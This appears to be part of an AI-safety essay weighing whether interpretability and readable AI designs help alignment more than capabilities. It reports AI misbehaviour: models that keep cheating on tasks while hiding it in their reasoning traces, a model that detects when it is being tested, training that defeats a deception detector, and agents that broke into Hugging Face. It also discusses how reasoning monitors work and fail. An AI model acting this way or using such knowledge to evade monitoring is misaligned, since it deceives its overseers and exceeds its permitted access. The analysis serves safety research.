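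Claude was therefore grading its own share of the work. If it tends to count shared work as its own, 26% is too high. But the same tendency would have inflated the February figure, so it probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. In the November follow-up, without help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents got better, so the two months aren't perfectly comparable.

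METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

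Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

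Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had collected this information for safety purposes, so the removal is a practical example of the worry about capability externalities.

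Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and one person's productivity can rise much more than the speed of the company's research.

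Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi notes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the gap between forecasts and reality grew between June and October. Both mistakes could be real, because agents that can only do short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time.

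### What the agents do, and what they need to know

OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August they also gave a lot of technical help and monitored many training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

OpenAI's November figures show that its agents succeed more often at some tasks than others. Some of the figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table mixes broad categories with narrower tasks, so some rows may overlap.

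| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Nearly all of these jobs use material that people can already read, such as source code, error messages and charts of a network's progress. An agent monitoring a training run has to notice when the error suddenly jumps, which it can do without knowing what algorithm the network is learning. The analysis category covers models as well as experiments, so some of that work could involve looking at a network's internal activity.

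This supports mishka's view that AI systems can improve readable parts quickly, but also Byrnes's observation that the code around an opaque network is already readable. A fully interpretable AGI would let agents work on the rest of the system too. How much that would speed up progress depends on how much of the current delay comes from the network.

People still supply most of the ideas. In interviews described in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on the first stage developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex suggested important ones. The account doesn't trace any of the ideas to interpretability research. If understanding networks gives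 people better ideas, it would help with the part of research that agents do worst.

Human review of the code that agents write is now holding up work at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

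Suppose writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast. The whole job becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. To go much faster, the engineer has to spend less time on the other half, which includes reviewing. The developers of a plainly coded AGI would be under the same pressure to approve changes that they hadn't read properly.

### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

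A doubled pace isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement that can keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, e is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and c is how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms.

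They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that r is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that c is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

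Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point, which makes the product about 0.6. Epoch finds that the best models gain about 14 points a year. At 9% a point, research would be about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and at 15% about seven times. Cunningham and colleagues think the response to better AI has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, but they also stress how uncertain the inputs are. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of r doesn't take this growth into account.

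Their condition also makes mishka's objection more precise. If people and AIs could improve a readable design three times as fast as an opaque one, progress would be three times as fast at first. But r wouldn't change, because it measures the percentage gain from a given percentage increase in effort. The process still wouldn't sustain itself with the other numbers as they are now.

To make it self-sustaining, readability would have to raise r from 1 to about 1.7, which means good ideas would have to run out more slowly in a readable system than in an opaque one. That might happen if each improvement helped engineers find the next, though it didn't happen with QuickSort.

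Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making a finished model run faster. It should help less with new architectures, because testing one requires training a network. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Alignment research could easily be part of that other work, because judgments about whether a model has a hidden goal are hard to check.

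METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

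### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented case of AI improving readable code that trains AI. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes a second program to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests each new version, and a database keeps a varied set of good versions for the models to edit next. AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine but improves programs for other jobs instead of its own code.

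In one project, it looked for a better way to split large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. Its solution made this operation 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. If the operation took up a share s of the training time, then

s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so s was about 5%. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the operation infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about low-level chip code in general: if it already runs at 50% efficiency, nobody can do better than double its speed. DeepMind itself called the gains moderate and said that each turn of the loop takes months.

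The speed-up didn't require anyone to understand Gemini, which remained as opaque as before. AlphaEvolve changed how the chips multiply Gemini's numbers, and that change didn't depend on what the numbers mean.

A rule written by AlphaEvolve is more encouraging for people who want readable systems. The short rule assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In DeepMind's comparison, it did better than a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to do the same job. Google also preferred the rule because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

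Being readable did not make this system perform worse, and a company chose it without any law or agreement requiring it to. But the job was narrow and easy to score, like chess, where developers eventually chose a neural network instead.

### Training a model on what it is thinking

It is harder to find cases in which developers used knowledge of a model's internals to improve its performance. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published one in February 2026. Its researchers trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to detect claims the model had probably made up. They then used the probes' readings as rewards in reinforcement learning to teach the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims.

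The resulting system was 58% less likely to make false claims, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. This is useful to customers and makes the model more honest about what it doesn't know. But the result doesn't show any increase in general ability, and the method depends more on access to the model's activity than on understanding its algorithms.

The method could matter more for capabilities if it works for other tasks. Developers can easily train models on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but they have more trouble with tasks such as writing a good research plan. If a model's internal activity reveals when it has done such a task badly, developers could use that activity to check its work easily. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks that are easy to check, so the method could extend that progress to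 many more kinds of work.

Training on these signals also creates a safety risk, because it rewards the model for anything that improves the probe's reading, whether or not the model's behaviour has improved. A developer who trains a model against a deception detector might end up with a model that still deceives people and a detector that no longer catches it. Some safety researchers therefore think developers should use interpretability only to check models, not to train them.

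Neel Nanda has argued that studying such training is still reasonable. As a precaution, Goodfire read the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. Developers could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, although training could affect those too if they measure much the same thing as the detectors used in training.

Developers can also use knowledge of a model's internals to hold capabilities back. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would make Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people trying to build advanced language models, and listed activation steering as one of its methods (Willison, 2026). It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of requests and didn't plan to tell affected users. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

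The policy would have slowed other developers but not Anthropic. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued that a company wanting to slow recursive self-improvement should instead stop using its own best model for AI research. Steering a model may therefore affect which developers make progress more than it affects the speed of progress.

### Models that describe their own workings

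An AI would have to know its own algorithms to rewrite them. Several experiments have tested whether language models can learn anything of this kind about themselves.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices based on randomly chosen preferences. When choosing a flat, for example, the model might learn to give natural light three times as much weight as quiet. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the model how much each quality mattered, its answers were fairly accurate. Further training made them more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of decision.

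Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, what would happen if part of their internal activity changed, and which words in the input affected the answer. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. If this holds for stronger systems, an AI may have an advantage over people in understanding its own network, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2002.

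Models are much less reliable when nobody has trained them to do this. Jack Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic added a direction representing a concept to Claude's internal activity and asked whether Claude noticed anything unusual. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

This is a long way from an AI that can write itself out as code. A model that can accurately report that it weights light more heavily than quiet still can't report how its network recognises a well-lit flat from a description, and it would need that information to write a better procedure. But such reports are already close to what an auditor needs, which is mainly to know the model's goals. At this stage, self-description probably helps alignment more than capabilities.

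That advantage depends on the reports being honest. Plunkett and colleagues could check the model's answers because they had chosen the weights, and Lindsey knew which concept he had added. When a model picks up a goal by accident, nobody has a known answer to check its report against. A misaligned model that understood itself well could also use that understanding to give more convincing false answers.

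### What became of the 2023 expectation about agents

In 2023, Christiano thought language-model agents would be relatively safe because developers would build them from steps that people can understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers were unlikely to keep building them this way. He expected them to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, and thought those agents would be hard to audit or align.

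Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how AI agents would develop. Christiano expected models to gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, compared with answering immediately. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked, while Habryka expected it to make a big difference. Habryka also predicted that reasoning traces would become less faithful as models became more capable, and that models would do more of their reasoning internally.

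Another participant cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by having a language model write code. Tests showed that its separate, human-designed parts improved its performance. The participant thought people would usually assemble something like this before anyone could afford to train an agent for the same task. Habryka suspected this was because outsiders couldn't train the models themselves. He thought that if OpenAI wanted such an agent, it would rely mostly on reinforcement learning and use a much simpler program around the model.

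Christiano was right about reasoning, since models that write out long reasoning traces do far better on hard problems than models that answer at once. But he was wrong about training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, without showing it examples of human reasoning. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

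R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made performance slightly worse, but DeepSeek accepted that because people preferred readable answers.

Agents developed in much the same way. OpenAI trained deep research, an agent it released in February 2025, end to end on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Coding agents also improved mainly through better models, while the programs around them stayed fairly simple. Habryka's forecast of how companies would build agents was therefore much more accurate than Christiano's. But Habryka also predicted that internal reasoning would take over, and that hasn't happened so far, since these agents still write long traces.

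The human-designed steps Christiano hoped for therefore matter less than they did in 2023, and people who want to follow an agent's work must mostly rely on its traces.

### How much the traces still reveal

Reading the traces is worthwhile. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker tested ways to catch a model cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. This is a much clearer benefit than most of the white-box tools in AuditBench gave, and the monitor needed no knowledge of the model's internals.

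The same researchers found that developers could lose this benefit by penalising bad thoughts during training, because the model could keep cheating while showing less of it in its traces. They recommended against training directly on the traces. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from several companies and institutes called reasoning traces a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to track how well people can monitor the traces.

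OpenAI did this for its models in December 2025. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and the amount of reinforcement learning then in use didn't seem to have made monitoring much worse. A developer could also get more informative traces by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. It could match the capability of a larger model that reasoned less, but it would need more computing power to answer, which OpenAI called a monitorability tax.

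OpenAI has since said that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra were less monitorable than those of earlier models. In its September report on research, it also warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace. This is one developer's account of one model, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. But the decline is the outcome Habryka feared, and it affects the most widely used kind of AI system that people can partly read.

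Nobody has shown that Astra had to become less monitorable to become more capable. If the two changes are connected, developers will have to give up some performance to keep their agents readable; otherwise, a change in training might restore the traces with little loss of performance. The monitorability tax suggests that developers could at least regain some readability by using more computing power, if they are willing to pay more for every answer.

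OpenAI accepted some delay for safety in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it extended its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

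Developers would probably react the same way to a rule that restricted only models with unreadable traces. They would move the computing power to models the rule didn't cover, and much of the research would continue. Some of that research might go into making capable models with readable traces, since those would have become more valuable.

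## How researchers weigh the two effects

Most of the AI safety researchers who have publicly debated this think interpretability research has done more good than harm so far. They disagree about whether that will remain true as the research improves, and about how much of it to publish. Nearly all of them were discussing methods for interpreting models after training. Their reasons mostly apply to interpretable architectures too, except that a team that publishes an interpretable AGI releases a working system as well as an insight.

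### Soares's support and its limit

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called interpretability some of the best research that many people can work on in small steps. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter, it would produce serious capability gains "before it saves us". He thought researchers would have to start working in private before that happened.

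His argument depends on which benefit comes first. Suppose understanding grows from 0 to 100, engineers can build much better networks once it reaches 40, and people can reliably align an AGI once it reaches 80. Papers that take the field from 40 to 80 would then speed up AI development before anyone knew how to reliably align an AGI. The small gains from studying attention sinks fit this order, but they are weak evidence that large gains will also come before reliable alignment.

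Soares thought it much more important for people who work directly on capabilities to stop publishing than for interpretability researchers to do so. He admitted that he had no good solution, and wrote the post mainly so that people could discuss the tradeoff openly.

One commenter had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities much, because most advances came from trial and error. A conversation with Oliver Habryka and others suggested that this might change. As models get larger, each trial costs more, so developers have more reason to look for ideas in ways other than trial and error. A budget of $100 million pays for 1,000 trials at $100,000 each, which leaves room for many bad guesses, but only ten at $10 million each. However, developers can still test many ideas on small models, and AI agents now run many of the experiments, which makes guessing less expensive again.

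Another commenter argued that effective alignment research is almost by definition capabilities research, because being able to steer a powerful AI makes it more useful. The commenter imagined studying how values survive self-improvement by letting a system change itself drastically inside a small, closed world. Any technique that made this work could also help someone who wanted self-improvement but didn't care about the values. The experiment proposed under Mayer's post, in which weak, readable systems rewrite themselves, would have the same problem.

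### Whether publishing does much harm

Marius Hobbhahn was more optimistic in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022). He borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. A laboratory that creates a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine may end up with only the virus. By contrast, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or better ventilation, protects people without giving an attacker anything.

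Hobbhahn thought many interpretability tools were like the vaccine. A developer who discovers that an AI is dangerous can switch it off immediately, but one who discovers an inefficiency still has to design and test an improvement. He also thought that people could improve a network's capabilities without understanding it, but probably couldn't align it that way in the long run. The advantage for alignment was clearest for general methods and nearly absent for a very good explanation of one phenomenon.

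The first reason depends on the tool finding the danger and the developer acting on it. White-box tools often failed to find the danger in AuditBench, and a developer in a race may hesitate to switch off its best model. The second reason has held up better, since trial and error still produces most capability gains.

The next year, when he wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* with Lawrence Chan, Hobbhahn was more cautious. Worries on Twitter about H3 had helped prompt the post, according to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Hobbhahn and Chan now thought the benefits to alignment and capabilities were probably proportional. This is compatible with his earlier view, because alignment could gain three times as much as capabilities in every case. But tools that help alignment without helping capabilities would then be harder to find.

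They still considered publication good by default. It lets more people build on the work, helps newcomers get jobs, and brings criticism that improves the results. They weighed these benefits against some dangers besides faster capabilities. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers might train their models to pass it. Future AIs might also read about the methods people use to examine them.

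The commenter who had stressed how few people work on interpretability called most of these considerations small and strongly favoured publishing. They argued that people who try full-time to get more out of training find it hard, so someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. They also thought LessWrong rewards people for being too cautious. A contributor to the post, who signed as Richard, agreed that nearly all such work should be public, because there are many bigger things to worry about.

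Someone, probably Habryka, replied that anybody trying to build AGI as fast as possible would do a good deal of interpretability research and would want to hire Chris Olah and other leading researchers in the field. Many of the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build a weapon either.

The same person roughly estimated that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%, which might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how likely extinction is to begin with. If AGI is ten years away, a 10% increase in speed brings it about 11 months closer. On these figures, losing a year would raise the chance of extinction by about 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Habryka guessed that generic interpretability research is still worth doing on balance, though he felt very uncertain.

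The two sides came closer when somebody asked whether the inventor of a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in plain terms should publish it. The commenter who favoured publishing wasn't sure. The main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would have nearly finished that research. So even someone who sees almost no danger in today's papers might agree with Soares about the papers that would matter most.

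James Payor thought that researchers were already publishing too much. In his view, interpretability gives people a margin of understanding, which capabilities researchers use up by building larger and more complicated networks. He liked Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been pretty harmful, and cited Hyena as an example of what it had inspired. Neel Nanda answered that the same publications could draw many good researchers into interpretability.

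A commenter with mathematics students at the University of Melbourne similarly argued that academics will publish something anyway, so moving them from capabilities to interpretability is an improvement even if their new work also has uses for capabilities. This is a good argument for recruiting people who would otherwise speed up AI directly, but a weaker one for recruiting people who would otherwise do safety research with no capability uses.

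### Who pays for the research

Some participants also argued about motives. Habryka thought Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under pressure to help the rest of the company, if only because their colleagues would be most excited by work that improved capabilities. Others expected the team to choose its own research topics and the company to influence it mostly through hiring and culture.

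Olah had already described Anthropic's procedure in general terms. The company weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and sent difficult cases to a formal review. It didn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. Olah declined to explain what the company considered safe because he thought discussing it in detail would be irresponsible, so outsiders can't check whether the company weighs the benefits and risks well.

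*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) compares interpretability to the space race. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon required very similar technology to hitting a Soviet city, so governments had a military reason to fund scientists who dreamed of space. AI companies may similarly prefer to support safety research that also improves their products, so their funding isn't good evidence that the research helps safety more than capabilities.

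One reply was that interpretability's benefits to capabilities are spread across the whole field. If Anthropic publishes a finding that gives every engineer a slightly better intuition, its rivals gain as much as it does. Companies usually spend too little on research whose benefits they share with rivals. This seems right for general insights, but if an interpretable architecture made one company's models better or more reliable, that company would have a direct reason to pay for it.

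In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that interpretability was a poor way to counter deceptive AI and was meant to serve too many purposes at once. He also warned that any success in using it for safety would probably help capabilities. He later proposed Constructability with Épiphanie Gédéon. He prefers readable designs because he doubted that people would understand opaque networks well enough, not because he is enthusiastic about interpretability in general.

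### Six months for better tools

A commenter called 1a3orn replied to Soares that people who recommend secrecy tend to picture interpretability as a theoretical subject that a single great insight might solve. If they are right, a small group could keep the insight to itself without losing much. But 1a3orn thinks interpretability is partly about making good software, which gets better because many people use it, complain about it and fix it. PyTorch, the free library that most AI researchers use to build networks, improved this way.

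The difference between closed and public development compounds. If each useful change makes a tool 10% better, a closed group that makes five changes ends up with a tool 1.6 times as good, while a public project that makes 20 ends up with one 6.7 times as good.

1a3orn expected widely used interpretability tools to increase capabilities and accepted that tradeoff. They compared two possible worlds five years in the future. In one, capabilities are six months further along, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so. In the other, AI is six months behind and nobody has the tools. 1a3orn preferred the first, but said the comparison might be the wrong way to think about the problem.

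The trade is attractive if people use the tools to find dangerous goals. If they mostly use them to get better benchmark scores, AGI still comes six months sooner, but with much less gain in safety. The tools would also have to work, and the experiments with planted faults gave mixed results on whether they do. And 1a3orn only supposed the figure of six months, so someone who expects a readable architecture to bring AGI forward by several years could agree about the value of the tools and still reject the trade.

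### How opinions have changed since 2025

People who run and work on interpretability teams have come to different views. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described understanding AI as overridingly important and wanted it to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He suggested using chip export controls to keep a lead over China, then devoting part of that lead to interpretability. He also expected Anthropic to gain commercially from being able to explain its models. He therefore advocates both effects, roughly as the rocket analogy would predict.

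Nanda has become less ambitious about mechanistic interpretability. He told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he once saw a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and now sees a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expects researchers to understand AI deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy systems as capable as people. He still finds the field useful but thinks it has become too popular compared with other alignment research.

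In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from later that year, Nanda gave an example of what he now wants. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly, but it was much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts stating that it was being tested and prompts stating that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests, the model became less likely to treat the tests as tests, and some bad behaviour appeared.

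This method is very simple and offers almost no insight into how to build a better network. If most future successes are like this, alignment will gain more than capabilities. But if Nanda is right that deep understanding won't arrive in time, the dangerous stage that Soares described may not arrive either, at least for opaque networks. An architecture that is readable from the start could still reach that stage, which makes Mayer's proposal both more valuable and more worrying than ordinary interpretability.

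Potts takes almost the opposite view from Soares on what researchers should look for. He wants methods that lead clearly from analysing a model to improving it, because he thinks they answer the complaint that interpretability is useless. Nanda had written in 2023 that he'd be sad to see a field in which people gained status by making models better. Potts includes safety among the improvements he cares about, but researchers who follow his advice will probably find more gains in capability than in safety, since capability gains are easier to measure.

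Surveys give limited help in weighing the two effects. In 2025, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a ranking of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, based on answers from 53 specialists. The specialists rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that another $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. Most of the top-ranked areas were ways of testing and monitoring AI, including tests for deception. Small differences in rank mean little because so few specialists were spread over so many areas.

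In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers, who tended to disagree that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Soares and 1a3orn could both disagree with that statement, so the result doesn't distinguish between their positions. In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users of leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about a fifth thought this more likely than not. Neither survey asked researchers to compare how much interpretability helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities.

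### What a day of acceleration costs

If understanding a system speeds up AI by a day, it may ultimately reduce the time left to prepare by less than a day. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano argued that some early progress slows down later progress. If developers neglect language-model agents until the agents suddenly become profitable, they will then find many easy improvements at once, whereas finding those improvements now would leave fewer for later.

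Suppose one day of acceleration now gives back g days later, and each later day is worth v days now. Then

net gain = g × v − 1

measured in present days. Christiano guessed that improving language-model agents would give back half a day, and that a later day would be worth about twice as much. With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the net gain is zero. He had sympathy for values of g anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8. The same acceleration could therefore cost a whole day or gain most of one.

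He valued later days more for two main reasons. Once AI systems are powerful, researchers can study failures in systems much like the ones they worry about. Governments also respond more when they can see what AI can do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. If v is 4 instead of 2, acceleration breaks even when g is only 0.25.

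But g depends on the kind of progress. Speeding up everything by one day brings AGI exactly one day closer, so g must average zero across all forms of progress. Christiano expected g to be higher in areas with little investment, because they can easily expand later. He expected it to be below zero for progress in making more and better chips.

Interpretable architectures have received very little investment, which suggests a high g. But if mishka is right that each improvement to a readable system makes the next one easier, early progress would speed up later progress instead of slowing it down. If a day of acceleration now brings another half day later, g is −0.5, and with v = 2 the result is −2. The dispute is therefore about whether the easy improvements run out, which Christiano's calculation doesn't settle.

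His estimates are also from 2023. Companies now report that AI agents do a large share of their research, so some of the valuable "later" time has probably arrived. By his reasoning, losing a day now, in October 2026, should count for more than it did in his estimates.

Christiano also made a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the costs of acceleration. His guess covers information such as test results and descriptions of what agents can and can't do. It doesn't cover interpretability or the publication of a new architecture. His view on testing had some support. When Open Philanthropy planned to fund better measurements of what language models can do, it asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether this would be good on balance, and 25 of the 30 who replied were positive.

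### An illustrative break-even test

A simple model can combine these judgements. The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose that a readable architecture removes a share b of the risk of disaster wherever developers adopt it, and that they adopt it with probability a. Suppose also that it brings AGI forward by t years, and that each lost year would have reduced the risk by a share k. Readability wins if

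a × b > k × t

If b = 0.3, the design removes 30% of the risk where developers use it, and if k = 0.1, a year of preparation removes 10%.

| Adoption (a) | Years lost (t) | Benefit (ab) | Cost (kt) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Readability wins |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Readability loses |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Readability wins |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Readability loses |

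The design needs a two-thirds chance of adoption to break even if the speed-up is two years, but only a one-in-six chance with 1a3orn's figure of six months. The last row describes a design that almost nobody adopts but from which rivals still learn enough to save half a year. Weight-sparse transformers could turn out this way.

The value of k matters as much as adoption does. If the total risk is 10%, Habryka's range of 0.1 to 1 percentage points for roughly a year corresponds to a k of about 0.01 to 0.1. The table uses the top of that range. With k at 0.01, the harm from a two-year speed-up is only 0.02, and a 7% chance of adoption is enough for the benefit of readability to outweigh it. Mayer would probably choose a low k and Byrnes a higher one.

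Christiano's argument would reduce the lost time further by multiplying it by (1 − gv). If g = 0.25 and v = 2, this effectively halves the lost time and changes the second row from a net loss to a net gain. If g is negative, the lost time increases instead.

The model leaves out mishka's main worry, runaway self-improvement. A crude way to include it is to add a cost r for the share by which readability raises the risk in this way:

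a × b > k × t + r

In the first row, readability has a net benefit of 0.1, so it would do more harm than good if r were larger than 0.1. When the total risk is 10%, that means adding more than one percentage point of risk. Someone who thinks readable code gives an AI even a 2% chance of escaping control in this way, when opaque code wouldn't, should reject the design at these values, however quickly everyone adopts it.

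The model also treats the quantities as independent, although an efficient design would probably be high in both a and t. It assumes that partial adoption gives proportional protection, which is wrong if a single unreadable AGI can cause the whole disaster. And it counts lost time only as a harm, although earlier AI could also save lives sooner.

### Sharing within trusted groups

Several proposals try to keep the benefit to alignment while reducing the boost to capabilities. Soares would like a network of people from different organisations who share interpretability findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan suggest sharing work more widely the less it could advance capabilities. Researchers would first send work with high capability potential to a few trusted people.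 They could post less sensitive work on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and send only harmless work to a large conference. When in doubt, they should wait, because they can't take back a finding once it is online.

Such a network would need preparation. A contributor signing as Lucius pointed out that organisations had no established way to exchange sensitive results, and wanted them to start using non-disclosure agreements, even ones based only on honour, before they needed them. Payor suggested a version of a public paper archive in which authors choose who may read their work and legal documents forbid using that work for capabilities without permission, though he couldn't quite picture it working.

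Leaks are one reason to doubt that a research network could keep its work secret. If 50 people know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the secret has a 61% chance of surviving the first year and only a 22% chance of surviving three. With ten people, it has a 74% chance of surviving three years. A network large enough to make quick progress is therefore also likely to leak. But keeping the work secret for two years would still delay rivals by two years, which may be all the network needs.

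MIRI adopted a much stricter policy in 2018, when it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided that releasing them would help safety. One of its new projects was to look for foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to training networks by gradual adjustment. This was close to what Mayer proposed years later. MIRI chose nondisclosure because it feared that a real advance would also help people who wanted to build AGI quickly, and because it wanted its researchers to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share.

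At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this research push had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI's nondisclosure policy may have worked as intended, since no known capability gain came from the research. But outsiders can't tell whether the idea was bad, the team was too small, or outside critics would have found a way forward, so someone starting a similar project today can't learn much from MIRI's attempt.

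Secrecy also removes a check on mistakes, because outsiders can't compare conflicting explanations they haven't seen. A closed group might rely on a wrong explanation of its own AI for years. And if another developer builds AGI, the group's findings lower the risk only if the group shares them with that developer, who can then use them for capabilities as well.

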